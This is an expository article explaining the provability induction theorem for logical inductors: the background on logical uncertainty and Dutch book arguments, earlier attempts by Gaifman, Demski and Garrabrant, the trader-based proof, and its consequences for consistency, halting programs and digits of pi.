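# Provability Induction: How Logical Inductors Learn to Believe Theorems Before They Are Proved

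## The problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, up to 2015

Provability induction is a theorem about logical inductors, a class of reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) defined the class in *Logical Induction*. Their definition requires, roughly, that no quick betting strategy can win unlimited money from a logical inductor's probabilities at limited risk. The theorem concerns lists of provable statements that a program can write out quickly. On day n, a logical inductor gives the nth statement on such a list a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, even if that statement is not proved until long after day n.

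The theorem belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Standard probability theory, strictly applied, does not allow it. Statisticians, philosophers and logicians had worked on this problem since at least 1950.

### Coins and digits

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output, for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin, because reasoning alone won't tell her how it landed. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, in which case she already has all the information she needs but has not done the computation.

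A laptop can compute that digit in a moment. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) instead uses the 10^100th digit, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of its ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, although the digit is a fixed number.

Mathematicians often hold graded beliefs like this. Before trying any divisions, a sensible person would give a very large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, since that is the density of primes near N. For a hundred-digit number, this is roughly 1 in 230. Such beliefs can also change without a proof. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces that Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. Experts had no settled opinion on it until William Thurston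 proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but a consensus formed that both were true. Morgan found this paradoxical. Corfield does not, because evidence for a general claim should raise confidence in a special case of it.

### Proofs and running times

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms, which are sentences in a formal language that we accept without proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can in principle list every theorem of PA by running through all finite strings of symbols, keeping the valid proofs, and printing the last line of each.

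A brute-force search for a proof of a particular sentence ends if a proof exists and otherwise runs forever, and no general procedure can tell in advance which will happen. It follows that no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, because with such a bound one could search that far and stop. Some short theorems therefore have only extremely long proofs. If PA proves no falsehoods, it also leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted. Kurt Gödel found the first examples in 1931, including one that expresses the consistency of PA.

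Computer scientists consider a task quick if a program can do it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. When n is 100, n^3 is a million steps, while 2^n, which is not polynomial, is about 10^30 steps.

### Why probability theory demands omniscience

One law of probability is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). For example, rain on Tuesday cannot be more likely than rain this week. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then the axioms of arithmetic imply φ, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of φ. Garrabrant and colleagues note that 1+1=2 also implies φ, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ must have probability 0. In either case, the laws of probability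 rule out assigning φ a probability of 10%.

Probability theory requires a coherent reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, a demand philosophers call logical omniscience. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime, but Frank Nelson Cole gave its factors in 1903. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implied that 0 = 1. Under a strict reading of probability theory, he therefore had no coherent set of beliefs about anything, and neither does anyone who believes an incorrect sum.

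The best-known reason for keeping the laws of probability, even if they seem too strict for reasoners with limited time, is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) developed. The argument treats a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she gives heads and tails 60 per cent each, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can construct one exactly when her prices break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* summarizes the argument's conclusion as the claim that a person's degrees of belief should satisfy the probability axioms.

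Suppose a reasoner prices a $1 ticket on φ, the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7, at 10 cents, and a bookmaker has already computed the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is anything else, he sells her one for 10 cents and never pays. He runs no risk, because logic fixed the outcome before the bet. He can do the same at any price strictly between 0 and $1. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that his customer does not, and Garrabrant and colleagues take up this objection. She is safe only if she prices every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at nothing, and no program can do that for arithmetic. Every limited reasoner therefore fails this test, and the test does not rank someone who gives φ a probability of 10 per cent above someone who gives it 99.

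### Attempts at repair

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. He wanted probabilities that a finite calculation could produce, and he proposed a weaker version of coherence for reasoners who have not finished thinking. Ian Hacking (1967) took a similar approach, in which the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) applies to a reasoner only once she has proved that A implies B. He called for a correspondingly weaker Dutch book condition.

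Until somebody computes the digit, the relaxed rule allows a probability of 10 per cent, but it also allows 99 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule does not answer the original question of what the probabilities should be before a proof is found. Also in 1967, Leonard Savage held that, without better information, one's probability for a distant digit should match the rate at which similar claims are true, but he had no general method for assigning such probabilities.

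Logicians came at the problem from the other end. They described the beliefs of someone who has finished thinking, and then looked for a way to approach them. The description goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. In Yuan's version, an assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- a logical truth has probability 1;
- logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities;
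- Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.

A model of PA is any structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and others have additional "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. An assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it can be obtained by drawing a model at random and letting Pr(φ) be the chance that φ is true in it, a characterisation that Yuan believes is Gaifman's. Theorems are true in every model, so they all get probability 1. The only uncertainty left concerns sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove, which do not include claims about particular digits of pi.

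In 2012, Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* gave a procedure by which a computer might approach such a state. The procedure builds a theory at random. A simple grammar generates sentences one at a time, short ones more often than long ones. Each new sentence is added to the theory unless it contradicts what is already there, and the process never stops. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually added. A contradiction is never added, so it has probability 0. A theorem can't contradict a consistent theory, so it is eventually added and has probability 1. If A is in the theory and A implies B, then B is eventually added too, so B is at least as probable as A.

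No computer can carry this out exactly, since there is no general test for whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation estimates the probability of A over many rounds. Round t draws random sentences until either A or its negation comes up. After each draw, the program spends time t looking for a contradiction and discards the last sentence if it finds one. Every contradiction can be found in some finite time, so as t rises, the share of rounds with undetected contradictions goes to zero, and the fraction of rounds in which A came up converges to the right probability. Demski did not offer this as a full answer to logical omniscience. He also mentions that the probability of a general law need not approach 1 as more instances are confirmed, a shortfall that Will Sawin and Demski later showed to be part of a wider impossibility.

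### Why the limit is too easy a target

Demski's procedure is coherent only in the limit, and much cruder methods reach the same limit for theorems. For example, a reasoner could assign probability 0 to every sentence until it finds a proof, then switch to 1. Its probability for each theorem converges to 1, as Gaifman's condition requires, but it never anticipates a theorem. (It does fail on sentences that PA cannot settle, because it assigns 0 forever to both the sentence and its negation.) Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reasoner is 100 per cent sure that a certain program outputs 0 and also 100 per cent sure that it outputs 1, until it can run the program. This is also compatible with coherence in the limit.

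Demski's approximations probably behave better than this. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, they assign the theorem a probability based on how well it fits the evidence, as they do for an unprovable sentence. Its probability should therefore tend to rise as its instances are verified. But Demski could not make this claim precise without further assumptions, and the convergence theorem does not support it.

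The difficulty led researchers to define the limit differently. In a companion paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call convergence "a fairly weak constraint" on beliefs at finite times. If 25 per cent of the answers to a class of questions have been yes, a good quick estimate for another question in the class is about 25 per cent. The limit for a single question doesn't reflect this estimate, because the question's probability converges to 0 or 1. They therefore considered a sequence of sentences, required the machine to assign each one a probability by a deadline, and studied the limit of those probabilities along the sequence. Provability induction has this form too, with the probabilities tending to 1.

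Garrabrant and colleagues base their test on Benford's law, by which powers of 3 start with the digit 1 about 30.1 per cent of the time (exactly log₁₀ 2). They use a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The second term is 3 raised to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it, whose first digit nobody is likely ever to know. A program passes if the probability it assigns to the nth term starting with a 1 converges to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This assumes that the first digits follow Benford's law and have no pattern that a quick program could exploit. A program could pass simply by having the constant written into it, so the aim is to find a general method that passes. The one they found searches for a simple class of sentences that contains the given sentence and has no simple subclass with a clearly different frequency of true sentences.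 Its drawback, which they acknowledge, is that it isn't designed to produce coherent probabilities.

### The Solomonoff-style predictor

Garrabrant had first tried a more natural approach. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction forecasts the next bit of a sequence by combining all the programs that reproduce the bits so far, with more weight on shorter programs. This method predicts as well as any computable one, up to a bounded amount of error, but is not itself computable. (Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers this a serious gap and regards the search for a computable universal predictor as a failure.) In June 2015, Garrabrant (2015) adapted the idea to limited computing time in a post titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. A slow machine E produces a sequence of bits. To predict a late bit of E, the predictor computes as many early bits as it has time for. It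 then draws random programs, favouring short ones and limiting the running time of each, until it finds one that gets all the early bits right. It uses that program, which may be randomized, to make the prediction.

There was a good argument that this would work. Suppose a program does well in general but gives poor probabilities on some family of hard questions. We can alter it to toss a coin with the correct bias on those questions. The altered program is penalized for being a little longer, but its advantage over the original grows without limit as the hard questions accumulate and must eventually outweigh the penalty.

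The counterexample came on 22 July, in a later post of Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015). It starts from a function f whose values are 0 or 1. Computing f(n) takes about 2^n steps, and no faster method predicts f(n) any better than a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. The machine E works like this:

- at an even position 2k, the bit is f(2k);
- at an odd position 2k+1, the bit is f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k), which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

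A program limited to about n² steps for position n cannot compute any of these bits, so the right probability of a 1 is 1/3 at even positions and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 at odd positions.

Trouble arises at the even positions that are powers of ten. By the time a program has to guess the bit at position 10^k, it has already guessed the bit at position 2k+1. It also now has time to compute f(2k+1), which takes about 2 × 4^k steps out of an allowance of 100^k. The bits at the two positions must be equal if f(2k+1) is 0 and different if it is 1, so the program can guarantee that its two guesses are consistent by copying or flipping the earlier one.

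The selection rewards programs that agree with their own earlier guesses. If the old guess was wrong, the program will fail the screening once the predictor has computed that far, whatever it outputs at position 10^k. If the old guess was right, copying or flipping it gives the correct bit every time. A program that instead tosses a coin at position 10^k, giving 1 with probability 1/3, gets through with probability only 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the true bit. Its weight relative to the copiers shrinks by that factor at every power of ten and goes to zero. The copiers therefore come to dominate the prediction, and they output 1 with probability 4/9 when f(2k+1) is 0 and 5/9 when it is 1. The prediction averages about 48 per cent and never settles on 1/3, even though the bits are 1 a third of the time.

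The old guess was made before the program had any information about f(2k+1), and it has no bearing on f(10^k). A sound reasoner that learned f(2k+1) would revise its probability for the bit at position 2k+1. The predictor cannot change an answer it has already given, so it adjusts its answer to the new question instead, which makes that answer worse.

The argument is persuasive but informal. In the comments on the June post, a reader found a gap in an earlier version, and Garrabrant repaired it by restricting the machine to two families of sentences. The reader agreed that the repaired version worked, though Garrabrant conceded that a formal proof had not yet been written. He still believed that any program would fail in the same way if it runs through Turing machines, scores them by how many answers they got right, and samples them by score and simplicity.

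## The 2016 theorem and its proof

Garrabrant's 2015 predictor failed because it could not change an answer it had already given, whereas a logical inductor can change its probability for any sentence on any day. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's September 2016 announcement of the result, the institute's researchers wanted a reasoner that could both pick up patterns in what is provable and settle on sensible frequencies for claims that look random, such as claims about late digits of pi. They had simple algorithms for each ability, but these seemed incompatible, and Garrabrant arrived at logical inductors while trying to achieve both abilities at once. The solution builds on the Dutch book argument but gives the bookmaker only limited time to work out each bet.

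### Prices, traders and worlds

Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n and never withdraws one. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem of PA therefore appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof is a million characters long does not appear until day 1,000,000.

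The reasoner is a market, a program that gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. As in the Dutch book argument, this price is the reasoner's probability for φ, and anyone can buy or sell a share in φ at that price. The share is worth $1 if φ is true. The market has to be computable, but it has no time limit.

A trader is a rule that issues buy and sell orders each day, based on prices up to and including that day's. Suppose a share in 1+1=2 costs 90 cents, a share in 1+1≠2 costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader that bets on simple arithmetic and against Goldbach's conjecture might buy four shares in 1+1=2 and sell three in 1+1≠2 and one in Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its rule for day n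 in time polynomial in n.

The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader might be able to profit no matter how the prices are set. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above profits at any price. If the trader has to move continuously from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

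Garrabrant and colleagues use what they call worlds to measure how well a trader is doing before the relevant proofs appear. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true. Plausible worlds can contain mathematical falsehoods, since nobody can quickly tell which labellings agree with PA. For example, 1+1=2 is false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process has published enough to rule those worlds out.

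Valuing shares by plausible worlds also lets a trader profit on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, in every plausible world at least one of φ and ψ is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth stays above some fixed level, on every day and in every world plausible on that day, but has no upper limit. For example, suppose the market prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

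A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This criterion avoids Eells's objection that a bookmaker needs to know only one fact that his customer does not. A trader with one digit of pi written into it can take some money from a logical inductor, but its winnings must eventually stop growing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

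### The statement

Let Γ be a consistent theory such as PA. Take any logical inductor whose deductive process eventually rules out all the worlds that conflict with Γ, and no others. Theorem 4.2.1 of Garrabrant and colleagues, provability induction, has two halves:

- If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of Γ, then P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.
- If ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Γ refutes, then P_n(ψ_n) → 0 as n → ∞.

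"Efficiently computable" means that some program can print the sentence φ_n in time polynomial in n. The program does not have to prove φ_n.

The paper's example is a program, prg, whose running time grows very fast. It outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Γ cannot prove that it always does. For any particular n, Γ does prove the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because we can run prg on n and turn the record of the run into a proof. The run may take longer than the age of the universe, but the sentence is short. These sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and their prices on day n tend to 1. If the deductive process finishes the nth run on day f(n), then for large n the price is already close to 1 on day n, which is f(n) − n days earlier. This holds however fast f grows. We cannot learn from the theorem which of the three values prg outputs.

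Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who tried to prove the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proofs. After enough of them had checked out, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. (For the theorem to apply, Ramanujan may make only finitely many mistakes.)

In "Logical Induction", a market assigns probabilities p_n to sentences φ_n "in a timely manner" if P_n(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0. That is, for every margin ε > 0 there is a day N after which P_n(φ_n) is always within ε of p_n. Despite the name, N can be enormous, and the theorem puts no bound on it.

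The choice to check the nth sentence on the nth day makes little difference. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then so are φ_2, φ_4, φ_6, … and φ_3, φ_5, φ_7, …. Applying the theorem to each shows that the prices of both φ_(2n) and φ_(2n+1) are close to 1 on day n, once n is large. The same holds for the sentence numbered n², 10n³ + 3, or any other polynomial in n with whole-number values. Sometimes the numbering can grow much faster than a polynomial. For example, the sentence "prg(2^n) is 0, 1 or 2" is hardly longer than "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", so its price on day n is also close to 1 for large n.

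### A trader that waits for proofs

Suppose the first half of the theorem fails for some sequence of theorems. Then for some fixed price below $1, say 90 cents, φ_n costs less than that on day n for infinitely many n. Consider a trader that buys one share in φ_n on the first such day, holds it until the proof of φ_n appears, then does the same on the next such day.

Suppose, for example, that the proof of φ_n appears on day 2^n, and the days on which φ_n is too cheap include days 3, 8 and 256. On day 3 the trader buys a share in φ_3. The proof of φ_3 appears on day 8, which makes the share worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader has now gained more than 10 cents and can buy a share in φ_8. When the proof of φ_8 appears on day 256, the trader buys a share in φ_256, whose proof appears on day 2^256, a number with 78 digits. By then the trader has gained more than 30 cents. It never had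 more than one unsettled share, so it never stood to lose as much as 90 cents.

Every φ_n is a theorem, so every share eventually settles at $1. By assumption, the current theorem costs less than 90 cents on infinitely many days, so after each settlement the trader can buy again. It therefore gains more than 10 cents infinitely often while its possible loss stays below 90 cents, so it exploits the market. No efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical inductor, so φ_n can cost less than 90 cents on day n only finitely often. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the price tends to $1.

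The trader holds only one unsettled share at a time so that its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose it instead bought a share in φ_n on each day n at 89 cents. By day 1,024 the proofs of φ_1 to φ_10 would have appeared, and it would hold 1,014 unsettled shares. In a plausible world where all of those are worthless, it would be down more than $900. Every bet eventually wins, but the possible loss grows without limit, so this trader would not exploit the market.

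The trader is so cautious that it buys no theorems between day 256 and day 2^256, however low their prices fall. The proof still works because exploitation has no deadline, but it gives no useful idea of how soon the prices have to rise. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader could exploit the same low prices faster.

### Two repairs

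The trader as described breaks the rules in two ways. First, it buys a whole share at 89.99 cents and nothing at 90 cents, so its orders do not vary continuously with the price. A sloping threshold fixes this. The trader then buys nothing at 90 cents or above, a full share at 85 cents or below, and a proportionate amount in between, such as half a share at 87.5 cents.

The trader can now hold fractions of shares in several theorems, so the limit of one unsettled share has to apply to their total. The trader stays within the limit by scaling each order by the unused part of it. If it already has half a share unsettled and today's theorem costs 80 cents, it buys half a share instead of a full one.

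Because the trader can buy fractions of a share, its purchases might shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, which would leave the profit finite too. Suppose this happened even though φ_n cost less than 85 cents on day n for infinitely many n. From some day on, the remaining purchases would total less than half a share. Once the earlier purchases had settled, more than half of the limit would be free. The next time the current theorem cost less than 85 cents, the trader would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction. So the purchases add up to infinity, and since the trader earns more than 10 cents per share, so does the profit.

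The other problem is that the trader must detect when a share has settled, and computing what the deductive process has published can take longer than a polynomial-time rule allows. (A brute-force search through all strings of up to n characters takes exponentially many steps.) Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the trader's checks. On day n, it spends at most n steps on each day m up to n, checking whether D_m settles the sentence. It may detect a proof late, so days 8 and 256 in the example are the earliest possible dates. But it eventually detects every proof, and it never treats a share as settled too soon.

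The proof for refutable sentences works the same way. The trader sells a share in ψ_n when it costs more than 10 cents, and keeps the money when the refutation appears.

### A shorter derivation

Provability induction also follows in a few lines from two other theorems about logical inductors.

By Limit Coherence, the price P_n(φ) of each fixed sentence φ converges to a limit P_∞(φ) as n grows, and these limits are coherent in Gaifman's sense. In particular, P_∞(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ. The abridged paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes the proof as much like a standard Dutch book argument, translated into the language of traders. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader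 could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, as in the example of 1+1=2.

Limit Coherence alone does not rule out a market that ignores every theorem until its proof appears, and Preemptive Learning fills this gap. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, whether or not they are theorems,

liminf_{n→∞} P_n(φ_n) = liminf_{n→∞} sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n).

Here sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n) is the highest price that φ_n reaches on day n or later (strictly, the least upper bound of those prices). The liminf of a sequence is the highest level that its terms eventually stay above, give or take any small margin. So if each φ_n reaches 70 cents on day n or later, its price on day n is already about 70 cents or more for large n. Otherwise a trader could buy at, say, 60 cents on day n and sell when the price got close to 70. A matching statement holds for the lowest prices, with limsup and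 inf in place of liminf and sup.

Now let every φ_n be a theorem. By Limit Coherence, P_m(φ_n) → 1 as m → ∞, so sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n) = 1 for every n. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore 1, so the left-hand side is too. No price is above 1, so P_n(φ_n) → 1.

This proof is short because the hard part is proving Preemptive Learning, where the trader again has to avoid running up debts. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that spends $1 every day but has to wait until day 4n to sell what it bought on day n for $2. By day n it has spent $n and received only about $n/2, so its debt grows forever even though every trade doubles its money. They prove a general lemma that prevents this by scaling down new trades so that the total still at risk never exceeds a fixed amount.

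The proof of provability induction in the main text of their paper instead uses a theorem about sequences that look random. In such a sequence, a fraction p of the sentences are theorems, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. For these sequences, P_n(φ_n) → p. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because if every sentence is a theorem, the fraction is 1 in every subsequence. The trader in this proof is essentially the repaired one above, which buys cheap theorems and waits for them to settle.

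The trader behind Preemptive Learning can sell its share in φ_8 as soon as the price has risen enough, without waiting for a proof. This may happen long before day 256. Proofs matter in the shorter derivation only because Limit Coherence uses them to guarantee that the price eventually rises.

Provability induction covers only the price of φ_n on day n, so the price might still fall before the proof appears. Another theorem, Persistence of Knowledge, rules this out for large n. Suppose p_1, p_2, p_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities and P_∞(φ_n) − p_n → 0. Then the largest gap between P_m(φ_n) and p_n, over all days m ≥ n, also tends to 0. For a sequence of theorems, we can take every p_n to be 1. So there is some N such that every φ_n with n > N costs at least 99 cents on day n and every day after. The trader in the proof looks back over the whole list each day, buys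 shares in any sentence whose price has slipped, and sells them once the prices have recovered. In the appendix, Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of this theorem for combinations of shares to prove provability induction a second way.

Persistence of Knowledge requires the limiting probabilities to follow a pattern that a program can compute quickly. Let Ack be the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out in digits, and let φ_n be the claim that digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7. Each limiting probability is 0 or 1, but presumably no fast program can compute which, so neither Persistence of Knowledge nor provability induction applies. Preemptive Learning still applies, and it implies that if, for every large enough n, the price of φ_n will at some point after day n be 10 cents before anyone computes the digit, then the price of φ_n on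 day n tends to 10 cents as n grows.

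## What follows from the theorem, and where it stops

Provability induction applies to any list of theorems that a program can write out quickly, so we can derive consequences by choosing a list. Useful lists are about the outputs of a slow program, the consistency of arithmetic, and which programs halt.

### Probabilities that add up

For the slow program prg, the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n tends to $1. This doesn't determine the prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", since not all of these are theorems. Provability induction alone would allow all three to be priced at 90 cents.

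But for each n, Γ proves that exactly one of the three is true, and a program can write out these theorems quickly. Suppose that on day n the three shares cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one of each for $1.20. Once the deductive process has finished the nth run, exactly one of the shares is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is 20 cents ahead whatever the output was. If the prices add up to only 80 cents, it buys one of each instead. If the total differed from $1 by at least some fixed margin on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat this forever, waiting for each bundle to settle before trading the next, and exploit the market. The three prices on day n must therefore add up to nearly $1 for large n, long before anyone can compute prg(n).

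Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version, Affine Provability Induction. It concerns sums of the form

A_n = c + a_1φ + a_2ψ + …,

where each sentence counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The coefficients can change from day to day and can even depend continuously on the prices, provided that a program can write out the rule for them quickly and their total size stays bounded. If A_n is at least b in every world consistent with Γ, then the value of A_n at day n's prices is at least b, up to an error that tends to 0. The same holds for "at most b" and "exactly b". Provability induction is the case where A_n is a single theorem and b is 1.

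For example, suppose prg(n) is 0 whenever a second program, helper, returns an error on input n. Then for large n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" on day n is at least about as high as the price of "helper(n) returns an error". Or suppose exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices eventually total about $3, and the total stays close to $3 as proofs appear and individual prices rise and fall.

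### Consistency up to a given length

Consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, then PA proves this sentence for every n, because there are only finitely many strings that short and we can check them all. The price on day n of the sentence for that n therefore tends to $1.

The length can also grow much faster than n. Let f be any computable function, such as f(n) = Ack(n,n). The sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" is still short because it contains the definition of f rather than the value f(n), so its price on day n also tends to $1. The same holds for consistent theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, since PA can also check finite strings for proofs in ZFC.

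A crude reasoner could match this by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But it would go on trusting an inconsistent theory whose shortest contradiction was too long for it to find. A logical inductor does better on any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories. Each sentence "the nth theory is inconsistent" is a theorem, since PA can verify the contradiction, so the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the contradictions are.

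### Programs that halt and programs that don't

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of programs, with an input for each, and each program eventually halts on its input. The record of each run is a proof that the program halts, so the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to $1, even if the run takes far longer than n days. If Γ instead proves that each program on the list runs forever, the price tends to $0.

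These results are consistent with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can decide which programs halt. They apply to a list on which every program halts, or on which every program provably doesn't. They don't guarantee that a logical inductor will separate halting programs from non-halting ones on a mixed list, and they put no limit on how long its prices take to become accurate.

Some programs run forever, but Γ cannot prove that they do. If PA is consistent, one example is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. A weaker result holds for a list of programs that never halt, whether or not Γ can prove this. For any computable function f, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0. Each of these sentences is refutable, because we can run the program for f(n) steps and see that it has not stopped. But the price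 of "this program halts", with no time limit, does not tend to 0 if Γ cannot refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues say such programs end up in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after an extremely long time.

### One sentence on one day

All of these results are about what happens far along a list, and they imply little about any single price. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is (Closure under Finite Perturbations). So we could set every price on day 23 to zero in a logical inductor, including the price of 1+1=2, and it would still be a logical inductor. A trader can place only finitely many orders that day, so the bad prices can add only a limited amount to its profit, and exploitation requires unlimited profit.

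A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if we replaced its prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the price of Goldbach's conjecture on any particular day. If PA proves the conjecture, the price will approach $1, but so will the price set by a reasoner that waits for the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer the partial answer that a sentence belongs to many lists. For instance, "prg(32) = 17" appears in both the list "prg(n) = 17" and the list "prg(32) = n", and the theorems constrain the prices in both. They hope these constraints give the sentence a reasonable price before anyone can run prg on 32. But it is only the 32nd sentence in the first list and the 17th in the second, and the prices may not become reliable until much later.

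### Late digits of pi

Provability induction also does not cover the claims that digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7. The prices of these claims tend to the long-run frequency of true ones, by a theorem about random-looking sequences that Garrabrant and colleagues call Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies. The main proof of provability induction uses the same theorem.

For the digits of pi, this frequency should be 10 per cent, assuming no quick rule can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less likely than usual. Nobody had proved that assumption in 2016. Yuan pointed out that year that it was not even known whether pi is normal, meaning roughly that every string of digits appears as often as chance would suggest. If the assumption holds, the price of the nth claim on day n is about 10 cents for large n. The price moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has settled the digit.

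Some unpredictable sequences have no long-run frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one from blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on identical sentences, where each block is true if a particular, very late digit of pi is even. The fourth block makes up 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences, so a single digit decides about 90 per cent of them. The share of true sentences therefore swings up and down forever. A reasoner who gives every sentence a probability of 50 per cent is right to do so, even though the share that are true will often be far from half. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by testing the sequence only with rules that pick sentences sparsely enough for earlier picks to be settled before many more are made. Under this version, the prices tend to 50 cents, provided the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

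### Instances and laws

The law "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is a separate sentence from its instances, and Γ cannot prove it. Its price converges to a value below $1, even though the price of the nth instance on day n tends to $1. This follows from the Non-Dogmatism theorem:

- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1;
- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.

To see why, suppose the price of the law did tend to $1. Then the price of its negation, that prg gives some other output on some input, would tend to $0. A trader could buy one share in the negation when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Since Γ never proves the law, on every day there is a plausible world in which the negation is true and each share is worth $1. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market,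 even though none of its shares ever pays out.

Protecting a false sentence in this way makes sense because PA has models with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. If Γ is PA, the law fails at one of the extra numbers in some of these models, while every ordinary instance still holds. The deductive process never outputs anything that rules out such a model.

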